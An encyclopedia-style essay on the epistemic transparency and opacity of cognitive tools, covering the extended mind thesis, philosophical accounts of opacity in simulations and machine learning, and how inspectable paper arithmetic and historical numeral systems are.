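# Epistemic transparency of cognitive tools: when a thinking aid lets its user see how a conclusion was reached

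## Cognitive tools and the two meanings of "transparent"

A cognitive tool is an artifact that people make or use to help with a mental task such as remembering, calculating or reasoning. Examples include shopping lists, multiplication tables, maps, pocket calculators and chatbots. These tools differ a good deal in how much they let their users see. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper can go back over every line of the working, whereas someone who uses a calculator sees only the product. A tool has epistemic transparency, or inspectability, to the degree that a given person can follow and check how it gets from input to output. The same tool can therefore be more transparent to one person than to another, since a page of working that an accountant understands immediately may mean nothing to a child.

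The psychologist Don Norman introduced the term "cognitive artifact" in the 1990s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he meant devices "designed to maintain, display, or operate upon information" in order to represent something, as a map represents a city. Edwin Hutchins, who studied how navigators think, drew the category more widely and included things that nobody made for the purpose. Micronesian navigators, for example, see the night sky as a compass of 32 points that express courses between islands. Hutchins was less concerned with where the category ends than with how people coordinate structures inside the head with structures outside it. He also denied that such a tool amplifies an ability its user already has. A shopping list does not change the shopper's memory but uses other skills, presumably writing and reading. If he is right, the skills needed to check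 a tool may have little in common with the skills the tool replaces.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the bolder claim that some tools are literally parts of their users' minds. Clark and Chalmers started from the computer game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees with a button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process in the world counts as part of thinking if it would plainly count as part of thinking had it happened in the head, which philosophers call the parity principle. On this view, the pencil marks in a long multiplication are as much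 a part of the reasoning as the mental steps between them.

The paper's most famous example concerns belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for her. They add a twin who once wrote 51st Street by mistake. The twin believes that the museum is on 51st Street, and he differs from Otto only in what is written in his notebook.

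Not every tool gets in. Clark and Chalmers pick out these features of the case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and that is why it is in the notebook.

They regard the past endorsement as an arguable requirement and the rest as crucial.

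This list does not include inspection, and automatic acceptance is in tension with it. Past endorsement comes closest, since Otto presumably had some reason to think the address correct when he wrote it down, but it is also the feature that newer tools most easily lose. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, describes an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at the home computer adds the things he wants. The parent made the list but has endorsed only part of its current contents. A chatbot's user has typically endorsed none of its answer beforehand. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions on several counts, except for a person unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. For such a person, a tool could meet the three crucial conditions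 even if they had no idea how it produced what it displays. Whether a tool extends the mind is therefore a separate question from whether its user can inspect it.

Clark has since turned to AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that "fluidly incorporate non-biological resources". He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of the coming age. Philosophers have long discussed this kind of fluidity under the name "transparency".

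### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

Martin Heidegger observed in 1927 that a skilled carpenter who is hammering well pays no attention to the hammer. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) explains that, for Heidegger, the carpenter is aware of the task but not of the hammer, the nails or the bench as separate objects. When the hammer breaks, the carpenter notices it again as a thing with a certain weight and size. Maurice Merleau-Ponty found the same pattern in perception. A blind person practised with a cane feels the kerb at the far end of it and does not notice the cane.

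Wheeler adds a case with more experimental detail, in which researchers fitted people blind from birth with a camera whose images drove an array of vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a short adaptation period, those who controlled the device themselves could reliably judge the number, relative size and position of distant objects, and they normally stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could feel the vibrations again by deliberate effort, but then they no longer perceived the objects. Such a tool has transparency-in-use, meaning that the user stops noticing it during skilled use, whether or not anyone can inspect its workings.

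A citizen who demands that a government agency or an algorithm be transparent wants to see how it works, which is close to the reverse of the other meaning. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish the two by preposition: a user sees *through* a transparent hammer, while an auditor wants to see *into* a transparent algorithm.

Each kind of transparency can occur without the other, which Wheeler calls a double dissociation. A person may understand precisely how a device works but keep noticing it because it is broken. Conversely, a person may use a device without thinking about it and be unable to tell how it works. A working device would also serve as the first example if its user understood it but was new to using it. Wheeler sets the second sense of "transparent" aside because he is asking whether designers of AI tools should keep aiming for the first.

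| | The user can follow and check the workings | The user cannot follow the workings |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool drops out of attention** | An abacus in practised hands | A chatbot that answers in fluent prose |
| **The tool holds the user's attention** | A notation learned last week | An unfamiliar machine learning program |

A tool such as the abacus can move from one row of the table to the other as its user gains skill. Heersmink notes that a beginner finds the abacus hard to use and has to attend to it, and that this attention falls away with training. The beads remain in plain view throughout, and a user who understands place value can slow down and check each movement. Which column the abacus belongs in also depends on the user. For someone who learned the movements by rote and could not say why ten on one rod becomes one on the next, the same abacus would belong on the right-hand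 side of the table.

A student in the second week of a logic course is in the opposite position to that rote calculator. She looks up half the symbols, loses her place and starts again, yet she can check every line of a proof against the rules. The notation is far from transparent-in-use for her, but it lets her see everything that bears on whether the conclusion follows.

A chatbot's replies are easy to read, but they come from a trained model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted on data rather than on rules someone wrote. The user never sees those numbers and couldn't interpret them. Some chatbots also print a series of steps with the answer. Those steps are further output, and it takes evidence to establish whether they describe the process that produced the answer. Andrada and colleagues put Edgerank, the algorithm that chose which posts Facebook displayed, in the same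 category for the average user, because people interacted smoothly with their friends through it without seeing how it selected posts.

An unfamiliar machine learning program combines both difficulties. A bank clerk who has just received one for scoring loan applications, for example, struggles with the controls and cannot tell why one applicant scored higher than another. Such systems may still be useful, but Andrada and colleagues expect them to be hard to control, especially when they go wrong.

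Andrada and colleagues also doubt that a technology could have high degrees of both properties simultaneously, which seems to count against the abacus as an example of both. Attention to a tool and attention through it do compete from moment to moment, as the blind users of the camera found, but a person can still be able to inspect a tool while not inspecting it. Andrada and colleagues' own example of Google Maps shows this. A driver on the road needs a display that does not intrude, but when planning the journey beforehand, the same driver may want to know why the program prefers one route and to change how it chooses. One program could serve both needs at different times, so the conflict between the two kinds of transparency is not a general justification for designing tools that users can't inspect.

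### Finer distinctions

"Seeing into" covers several things that a person might want to see. Andrada and colleagues group them under the name reflective transparency and divide them as follows:

- **Information transparency** is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its algorithms and its training data, so that people can judge whether it is fair, safe or fit for a purpose.
- **Material transparency** concerns the hardware, the energy it uses and the labour that goes into making and maintaining it.
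- **Transformational transparency** concerns what a tool does to its user, for instance whether constant use of satellite navigation changes a person's ability to find the way without it.

Epistemic transparency is closest to the information variety but requires more. A company could publish its algorithm, its data and every number in its trained model, and a loan applicant would still be unable to trace how the model reached one refusal. The process is epistemically opaque to the applicant in Paul Humphreys's sense, which applies when a person does not know all the epistemically relevant elements of a process at a given time. Disclosure may be necessary for inspection, but it is not enough, because somebody also has to be able to follow what the company disclosed.

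Heersmink distinguishes two kinds of transparency in the use of tools. Procedural transparency is how easily, and with how little conscious attention, a person operates a tool, as when Otto habitually opens his notebook. Informational transparency is how easily a person interprets what the tool displays. Most people can interpret a photograph at once but need training to interpret a brain scan. Both kinds are matters of degree, and Andrada and colleagues class both as transparency-in-use.

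That classification is a little too neat, because some of Heersmink's examples involve both meanings. For instruments such as weathervanes and voltmeters, he makes informational transparency depend on how well the user understands the causal connection between the reading and the thing measured. A person who knows why the wind turns the vane partly understands how the instrument works. Yet an apprentice can surely read a voltmeter quickly and correctly without much idea of what makes the needle move. With simple devices, ease of reading and understanding of the cause often occur together, which may be why one label seemed enough for both. With a chatbot they are completely separate, since any literate person can read its sentences even though almost nobody can trace how it produces them.

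Philosophers disagree about whether transparency-in-use matters to the extended mind. Some have held that a tool can be part of its user's mind only if the user stops noticing it while using it. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, reject this, and doubt more generally that facts about experience can settle where a mind ends. If they are right, a notation that a student has only half learned could be part of her thinking even while she struggles with it.

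### How the Macintosh changed the word

Among computer users, "transparent" went from one meaning to the other within a couple of decades. "Seeing Through Computers", a 1997 essay in The American Prospect by Sherry Turkle, a sociologist of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the change. When Turkle took a programming course at Harvard in 1978, the professor called the computer a giant calculator and reassured the class that programming had crystal-clear rules. In 1980, most users who spoke of transparency meant that they could "open the hood" and poke around. The Macintosh brought a graphical interface to the mass market in 1984. Its users also called it transparent, but they meant that attractive icons stood for their documents and programs and that they never had to go below the surface of the screen. By the time Turkle wrote, people ordinarily called a machine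 transparent when they could see how to operate it, without implying that they knew how it worked.

The Computer Museum in Boston made the same shift. In 1990 it opened a walk-through model of a computer, which traced a keyboard command down through layers of software to the changing patterns of electrons on a chip. The command belonged to a program for finding the shortest route between two cities. Many visitors left without understanding the idea of layers. When the museum revised the exhibit in the mid-1990s, its younger staff preferred to explain what a disk drive or a CD-ROM player does, and the new version no longer showed the algorithm.

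Turkle's worry is clearest in her interview with Marcia, a tenth-grader who was good at SimCity, a game about running a simulated town. One of the rules Marcia listed as most useful was that raising taxes always leads to riots. She could not tell a rule of the game from a rule of real cities, or ask how someone might have written the program so that higher taxes brought productivity and harmony. Turkle judged her a fluent "user" of the game but not a fluent thinker.

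These interviews and classroom scenes cannot establish how common Marcia's position was, or whether people who owned earlier machines reasoned any better about simulations. Those earlier machines were not fully transparent either. Turkle reports a 1996 meeting of computer teachers in Massachusetts, where one recalled that Logo, a programming language for children, was not about how the hardware worked but could teach about transparency "at its level". This remark about levels is perhaps the most useful thing in the essay, because Marcia could have spent a year studying her computer's registers and electrical charges without learning why taxes caused riots. She lacked a view of the model's assumptions in terms that a tenth-grader could follow.

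A tool's age doesn't determine whether its user can see how a conclusion was reached. An abacus can be opaque to someone who learned it by rote, and Logo, which ran on a computer, let children read and change every instruction they had given it. To judge whether a particular tool extends thinking and leaves the route to the conclusion open, one has to ask what it does for its user and at what level the user can follow it.

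## What makes a process epistemically opaque

A loan applicant can have every number in a bank's model and still be unable to trace why she was refused. Philosophers first described this problem for physicists. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had claimed that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2008) replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that people who rely on simulations cannot follow the steps from a theory to its predictions. He argued that before scientists began running such calculations on electronic computers in the mid-1940s, nobody had automated those steps so thoroughly that no human could examine their details.

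In Humphreys's sense, a process is opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. The same process can therefore be opaque to someone on Monday and not on Friday. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, which applies when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

### Ignorance that can end and ignorance that can't

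In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro distinguishes plain opacity, which depends on a person's state of knowledge and can therefore lessen as she learns, from essential opacity, which depends only on her capacities, which he assumes to be fixed. If a trainee cannot follow her firm's pricing spreadsheet in March but understands every formula by June, the spreadsheet was opaque to her in March, but not essentially opaque. San Pedro adds that both kinds come in degrees. In April the trainee presumably understood half the formulas, so the spreadsheet was less opaque to her than it had been in March. Humphreys allowed for degrees of opacity in a footnote, but left the reader to define partial and full opacity.

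Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider several readings of "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity. If it means logically impossible, hardly anything is essentially opaque, since a person could check a trillion sums without logical contradiction. A metaphysical reading would need an account of human essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and a physical reading would require choosing a physical theory. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, in which a process is essentially opaque to people if they can't justify its relevant elements within their limited time, space and mental capacity.

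This leaves open whether X may use tools. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians could not survey such a proof by hand. Paul Teller replied, as Beisbart reports in *Opacity thought through* (2021), that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, with a computer's help. Anyone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook is part of his mind should find Teller's answer tempting. But a mathematician who surveys a proof through a program depends on that program, which she may not be able to follow.

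Some critics doubt that the opacity of simulations is essential. Julian Newman blames it on poor software engineering and holds that modular, well-designed programs are not opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides details, because programmers use ready-made modules precisely to avoid thinking about how they work inside. They are right about the practice, but a programmer who can open the module when something goes wrong is better off than one who can't, because she can still learn how it works.

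### Opacity as a gap in a justification

Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "epistemically relevant element". Humphreys says relevance depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to include. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether users of scientific instruments need to know anything about what happens between input and output.

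Durán and Formanek replace the phrase in stages:

1. A process with *epistemically* relevant elements is more than a sequence of physical events. They treat it as a justification, something like an argument that runs from premises to a conclusion, and they treat the relevant elements as the steps of that argument.
2. A person can fail to know the steps because she has no access to them, for instance because the machine discards intermediate results faster than she can read them.
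3. She can also have access to every step and be unable to check them all against the rules. They call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time, where the amount of time depends on the person.
4. A process is opaque to X at t, then, if X lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all.

Durán and Formanek evidently mean that a process is opaque if people either cannot see its steps or cannot check them, since they say that most people with full access still could not do the checking. Taken strictly, though, the "and" in the last line means that a process with all its steps on display would not be opaque, even if checking them took a thousand years. The difference matters for trained models because the engineers who build them can usually print out every number.

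Their example of a transparent process is a program, written in the processor's own machine code, that displays "hello world". Someone who knows the basic circuits can justify each step of its execution. She may take the result of a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, as given because she already understands how it works. What counts as one step therefore depends on what the person already understands.

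Beisbart argues that Humphreys's definition fails to count computer simulations as opaque, however one divides them into steps. A run of a climate model is a single step if one describes it as solving some equations, and an enormous number of steps if one counts every addition. On the first description, the step is relevant, but a scientist can easily know its outcome. On the second, she cannot know every step, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation is not opaque by the definition, though Humphreys meant it to be. Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek avoid this problem, because nobody could check the whole computation by hand however one divided it up.

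Beisbart thinks it is too narrow to define opacity as the inability to check a method by hand, because people want more from a method than that. A correct computation shows only that the outcome follows from the model's equations and starting conditions. A simulation might predict a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres with no arithmetic errors, but the actual rise could still differ because the model leaves something out. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Durán and Formanek offer a different remedy called computational reliabilism, which holds that scientists may trust a reliable simulation without checking its steps.

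### Who is asking

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies a slightly changed version of Humphreys's definition to machine learning. He counts an element as relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Durán and Formanek asked whether an output is justified, whereas Zednik asks why it occurred. These questions differ because a person may have an excellent explanation of how a program reached a wrong answer.

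Zednik's main example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone. The teller who types in an applicant's details has to know what to enter in each field and which output to pass on. A colleague in the back office uses that output to decide on the loan. The engineer who maintains the system needs to identify what inside it turns the details into a score, and a regulator wants to know whether it breaks discrimination or privacy law. The applicant presumably wants to know what counted against her. A complete list of the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, would be useless to the teller and the applicant. It might help the engineer, but perhaps not much, since, as Zednik points out, many networks come to represent abstract features of their data in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters.

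Beisbart objects that if relevance varies like this, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about its elements. Zednik can avoid this result by tying relevance to a question and not to a person's curiosity. Once somebody asks whether the system counted the applicant's address against her, it is a matter of fact which elements bear on the answer, even if the teller has no interest in them. But calling a tool "opaque" is then incomplete unless the question is specified.

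### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) examines programs that classify and rank people or their messages, such as spam filters and credit-scoring systems. The paper distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which they operate.

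The applicant could run into all three kinds of opacity in turn. At first the bank keeps its model secret. A court then orders the bank to hand it over, but she can't read the file. She hires a statistician, who can read it but still can't tell her why the model gave her a low score. A court can remove secrecy, and teaching can remove a lack of training, at least for people with the time to learn. Only the statistician's difficulty is a serious candidate for essential opacity. Burrell traces it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning.

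In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel focuses on opacity that troubles even skilled users and designers. For example, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider detect about 600 million particle collisions a second and keep about 100 of them. Some of these physicists have called the prospect of using deep learning to choose which ones to keep "a nightmare", because they would not be able to reconstruct why the program discarded a given collision.

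Creel distinguishes transparency about an algorithm, about the code that implements it, and about a particular run of that code. Someone has functional transparency if she knows which algorithm the program follows. Climate modellers can lose this even when they wrote every line themselves, because over the years they add local patches that keep the model working but have no basis in theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. A programmer can lack it if she knows exactly what she wants to calculate but calls a ready-made function that silently does something else with her data. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors of this general kind in standard software by comparing the results of two packages.

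Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. When a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the measurements, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. Creel's other example is the scores courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the scores rely on past arrests, and police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the bias enters through the data, and a defendant's lawyer could study the algorithm and code for months without finding it.

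Creel argues that a person can have any one of these three without the others. A company that publishes its source code has therefore opened one of the three to inspection, and it may not be the one a complaint depends on.

### The slowed-down computation

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys thought a computation would become transparent if it were "slowed down to the point where, in principle, a human could examine each step". He concluded that the need for speed causes all opacity in this area and that, since people can't do without the speed, science has to stop insisting on transparency. Durán quotes the passage in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, where he argues for relying on reliability instead.

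A pendulum, which San Pedro also uses, is a good place to try the idea. If θ is the angle of the string from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, the pendulum obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Standard pencil-and-paper methods don't solve this equation for wide swings, so a program works forward in short time steps. If a weight on a one-metre string is released from rest at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the program multiplies −9.8 by the sine of 0.5 to get an acceleration of about −4.70. After one step of a hundredth of a second, the angular velocity is −0.047 radians per second and the angle is about 0.4995. The program then repeats the calculation from the new angle. A physics student could easily check the computation if it were slowed to one step a minute. She could also say what each line means, namely that gravity has pulled the weight back towards the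 middle by this much.

San Pedro instead simplifies the equation. For small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ, and substituting θ gives an equation with an exact solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. No step-by-step simulation is needed, and he concludes that simulations aren't necessarily opaque. He also raises the concern that the expert knowledge behind the simplification may only move the opacity elsewhere. The simplified equation is also accurate only for small swings. At one radian the sine is about 0.84, so treating it as 1 is a considerable error, and anyone interested in wide swings still has to follow the long computation.

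Creel thinks the obstacle is the size of a computation, and that Humphreys was wrong to blame its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too quickly to watch, but a person can examine a record of it afterwards. Someone who checked one multiplication a second without sleeping would need nearly 32 years to check a billion. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton asks whether a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in *reasonable* time, which Creel therefore considers an improvement. She adds that following one path through a program doesn't make the whole program transparent, since that path might lead straight to an error message.

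Even a checker with unlimited patience may not learn what she wants to know from a slow simulation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Each entry would make sense, because it would record that a molecule had moved from one place to another, but turbulence and temperature are properties of the water as a whole and would not appear in any entry.

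A large trained model can be opaque even when every step of its calculation is visible. Suppose a bank slows its loan model down so that a statistician can read each line. The first line says that 0.37 times −1.2 is −0.444, which is correct, as are the millions of lines after it. Creel grants that an observer could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network this way and so predict how it will classify an image. The observer still would not know why the network classified the image successfully or how much each unit contributed to the result.

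The lines the statistician has checked justify only the claim that *this model gives this applicant this score*, not the claim that the applicant is likely to default. The student with the pendulum also relies on something outside the computation, the equation of motion, but she can have independent grounds for it in mechanics, and each correct step extends that justification to her result. The loan model relies instead on the assumption that its several million numbers are good ones, and the bank's main ground for this is that the model predicted earlier loans well. That may be a good ground, but the statistician could have had it without reading any of the lines.

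Training alone does not make a process opaque in this way. Creel describes the perceptron, an early, simple network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs one if the total passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Suppose that training on past loans gave a steady job a weight of 2, home ownership 1 and a missed payment −3, and that the perceptron approves any total above zero. An applicant who rents, has a steady job and has missed a payment scores −1 and is refused. Each multiplication here corresponds to a consideration, so she can see that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. She can't see why a missed payment should count for −3 rather than −1, and someone would have to go back to the data to find out.

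Size and the interaction of many parts clearly play some role in why larger networks lose this readability, but Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers the source of the opacity unsettled. He examines five common properties of such networks and asks which are sufficient for each of two kinds of opacity.

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif compares the computational elements of a model to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing until they form words. He means this to apply to computer models in general. It seems true of the pendulum program at the level of its circuits, which add binary digits just as they would for any other program. In the code, though, one variable stands for the angle and another for the velocity, so the elements the student reads already have meaning. A neural network's code is readable too, but most of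 it consists of instructions to multiply and add, and one trained network differs from another in its numerical weights.

A person can have access to the steps of a process without grasping the reasons for its output. She has access to the steps if she can examine each operation and confirm that the machine performed it correctly. She grasps the reasons if she can say what about the case led to this output and why that should bear on the answer. This separation existed before electronic computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables during the French Revolution by dividing the work among many human computers. Each could carry out a small part without understanding the whole, while a leading mathematician could in principle check every stage. A person can also grasp the reasons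 without seeing the steps. A physicist knows why a pendulum slows down towards the top of its swing without looking at a single row of a simulation.

### Is everything opaque?

If one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, almost every process is opaque. Most people who multiply on paper can't explain why carrying works, and nobody can list the events in their own brain that produce a memory. The essay on the division of labour gives a similar example from Adam Smith, who wrote that the number of people who help to supply a common labourer with goods such as his coat "exceeds all computation". Humphreys later accepted that his definitions also cover non-computational processes, such as the workings of sophisticated instruments. A critic can fairly ask what we learn from calling a neural network opaque if the process of making a coat is opaque too.

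The restriction to *relevant* elements removes many of these cases. Someone who wants to know whether 47 times 36 is 1,692 doesn't need to know the chemistry of pencil lead, or even a proof that carrying works, if she has good reason to accept the rule. Treating opacity as a matter of degree helps with many of the others, because a page of arithmetic with one unexplained rule is far less opaque than a model with millions of unexplained numbers. Neither reply makes opacity rare, and it probably isn't. The objection does refute the idea that a tool is defective simply because it is opaque in Humphreys's sense.

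Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, offers a version that is easier to apply, in which a process is opaque if the decision-maker or responsible person cannot survey its steps "in a timely manner". He leaves aside whether the cause lies in physical reality or in a judgement that inspection would cost too much. The same program may thus be opaque to a doctor with ten minutes for a patient but not to an equally trained investigator with a year to study an accident. This version omits the difference between steps and reasons. A loan officer who could survey every multiplication in time would still be unable to give the applicant a reason for the decision.

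Anyone who claims that a tool is or isn't inspectable therefore has to say who would inspect it, how much time and training they would need, and whether they would learn the steps or the reasons behind a conclusion. The answers can differ sharply for the same tool. An auditor with six months and the complete file might confirm every step of the loan model, while an applicant with thirty days to appeal needs a reason, which the file may not contain.

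## How inspectable writing, notation and calculators are

Few people could audit a loan model, but nearly everyone can add 36 and 59. On paper the working looks like this, with the carried ten as a 1 above the tens column:

```
    1
    3 6
  + 5 9
  -----
    9 5
```

A person adding 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 under the units and 1 above the tens, and then adds 1, 3 and 5. Hutchins's *Cognitive Artifacts* describes this kind of arithmetic as a cycle of making marks, examining them and making more. Because the marks stay on the page, anyone can go through the steps again later.

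If she gets 85 instead, she may, for example, have forgotten the carry, or misread 59 as 49 and then added correctly. If she worked in her head, it may be impossible to find out which. If she worked on paper, a teacher can quickly tell without asking her, because in the first case there is no 1 above the tens and in the second the lower number is 49.

The written record still doesn't show how she got from 6 and 9 to 15. *The cognitive basis of arithmetic* (De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, 2010) reviews experiments on this step. When two digits add up to more than ten, adults are more likely to count than to recall the answer, and they sometimes add enough to reach ten first and then add the rest. Each of these methods would leave the same 5 and the same carried 1 on the paper. The missing step does little harm here because it is small enough for a checker to work out herself.

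The reason for carrying is also missing from the page. De Cruz and her co-authors set it out by treating a numeral as a sum of powers. In base ten, 36 is 3 × 10 + 6 and 59 is 5 × 10 + 9, so the total is

(3 + 5) × 10 + (6 + 9) = 8 × 10 + 15 = 9 × 10 + 5.

To add two numbers in any base *p*, a person adds the digits in each position and carries a 1 whenever their sum is *p* or more. Someone who knows this can see that the small 1 carried from the units column in base ten stands for ten, but people can check the sum without knowing it.

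### What place value puts on the page

Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain why some notations make such work easier. They argue that a number system is represented partly in the mind and partly on the page. In Arabic numerals, a digit's shape gives its basic value and its position gives the power of ten, so the middle 4 in 447 means four tens. The reader can see shape and position separately. The ancient Greeks wrote 300 as a single letter, and a reader had to remember that it meant both "three" and "hundreds".

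Zhang and Norman divide the multiplication of two such terms into five steps. For 30 × 50 they are:

1. Find the power of ten in each number (1 and 1).
2. Add the powers (2).
3. Find the basic values (3 and 5).
4. Multiply the basic values (15).
5. Attach the power to the product (1,500).

With Arabic numerals, a person can take steps 1, 2 and 5 from the positions of the digits. (Zhang and Norman once list step 4 in place of step 5, but their general rule gives these three.) For steps 3 and 4, the person has to remember what the shapes mean and the multiplication table. With Greek letters, the person does all five steps mentally, and Zhang and Norman conclude that the Arabic system is more efficient for multiplication.

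We can write 36 + 59 in other notations using the number tables in De Cruz and colleagues' paper, though the paper does not analyse addition. In Greek numerals, the sum is λϝ + νθ = ϟε. The shapes of λ and ν do not show that they stand for three tens and five tens, so a checker who knows that 3 and 5 make 8 has to remember separately how this applies to the tens.

In the older Roman notation, which doesn't use the subtractive IV, 36 and 59 are XXXVI and LVIIII. A person adding them combines the letters and sorts them into LXXXVVIIIII. Five I's make a V, which gives LXXXVVV, and two V's make an X, which gives LXXXXV, or 95.

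| Notation | The sum | What the adder supplies from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 36 + 59 = 95 | The values of ten digits and the sums of single digits |
| Greek alphabetic | λϝ + νθ = ϟε | The values of 27 letters (for numbers up to 999) and many more sums |
| Roman | XXXVI + LVIIII = LXXXXV | The values of a few letters and rules such as "five I's make a V" |

The Roman working shows every stage on the page, with no jump like the one from 6 and 9 to 15, and its rules would fit on a card. Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth found the same pattern when they modelled the paper methods on a computer, counting each act of reading, writing and remembering. De Cruz and colleagues report that the Roman method took many more steps but put little strain on working memory, while the Arabic method saved writing by doing more in the head. Place value therefore puts more of the work on the page than the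 Greek system does but less than the Roman one, so the quickest notation does not necessarily leave the fullest record.

Two notations can also hold the same information but differ in what a reader notices. Herbert Simon's example is a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Someone reviewing a list of the moves may easily miss that a player with 2 and 8 was about to win with 5. If she arranges the numbers in a square, with rows 4 9 2, 3 5 7 and 8 1 6, the game becomes noughts and crosses and the threat is obvious.

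Readers can inspect written reasoning only if they know the notation. In Mesopotamia around 3200 BC, the sign for a head was a picture of one. *On Tools Making Minds* (Overmann and Wynn, 2019) describes how such signs became less like pictures over some 800 years, as practised readers learned to recognise them by their features. The result was cuneiform, a better tool for scribes that could express the sounds of a language. Nobody could read it without training, and untrained people could make out less of it than of the earlier pictures.

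### Thinking less with the help of signs

Notation lets people see what they did, but people have also long valued it for nearly the opposite reason, that it lets them stop thinking about what the signs mean. In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, translated 2004), Leibniz gave the example of a polygon with a thousand equal sides. He reasoned about it using the words "side", "equality" and "thousand" without thinking through their meanings, remembering that he knew them and could explain them if necessary. He called this "blind or symbolic thinking" and found it in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else, because nobody can keep all the parts of a complicated notion in mind at once.

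Leibniz also warned that people who understand the phrase "the fastest motion" may wrongly suppose that they have an idea of it. If a wheel turned with the fastest motion, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster than a nail on the rim, so the phrase contradicts itself. A person who reasons from a definition with a hidden contradiction can reach contradictory conclusions even if every inference is valid. Checking the inferences one by one would not reveal the fault, because it lies in the definition.

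Schoolbook algebra has a similar trap. Let *a* = *b*. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling the common factor gives *a* + *b* = *b*, or 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. The cancelling looks like any other, but it divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. The mistake is on the page, and a reader can miss it because she is treating the letters as shapes to move around.

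Leibniz regarded any correct calculation as an argument in proper logical form, meaning that its conclusion follows because of that form. He thought people could keep using symbols, but he wanted them to make sure that a definition describes something possible before they calculate with it.

Alfred North Whitehead took a more favourable view of working without thought. He held that civilisation advances as people increase the number of "operations which we can perform without thinking about them", and he compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and which a general should save for decisive moments. *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) treats the sentence about civilisation as a forecast of automation. That reading stretches it somewhat, because Whitehead was discussing algebraic symbols, such as those that let a reader see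 at a glance that *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* are the same. He was praising transparency-in-use. A mathematician who rearranges an equation by eye still has both versions in front of her, while an automatic machine may leave her with only the last line.

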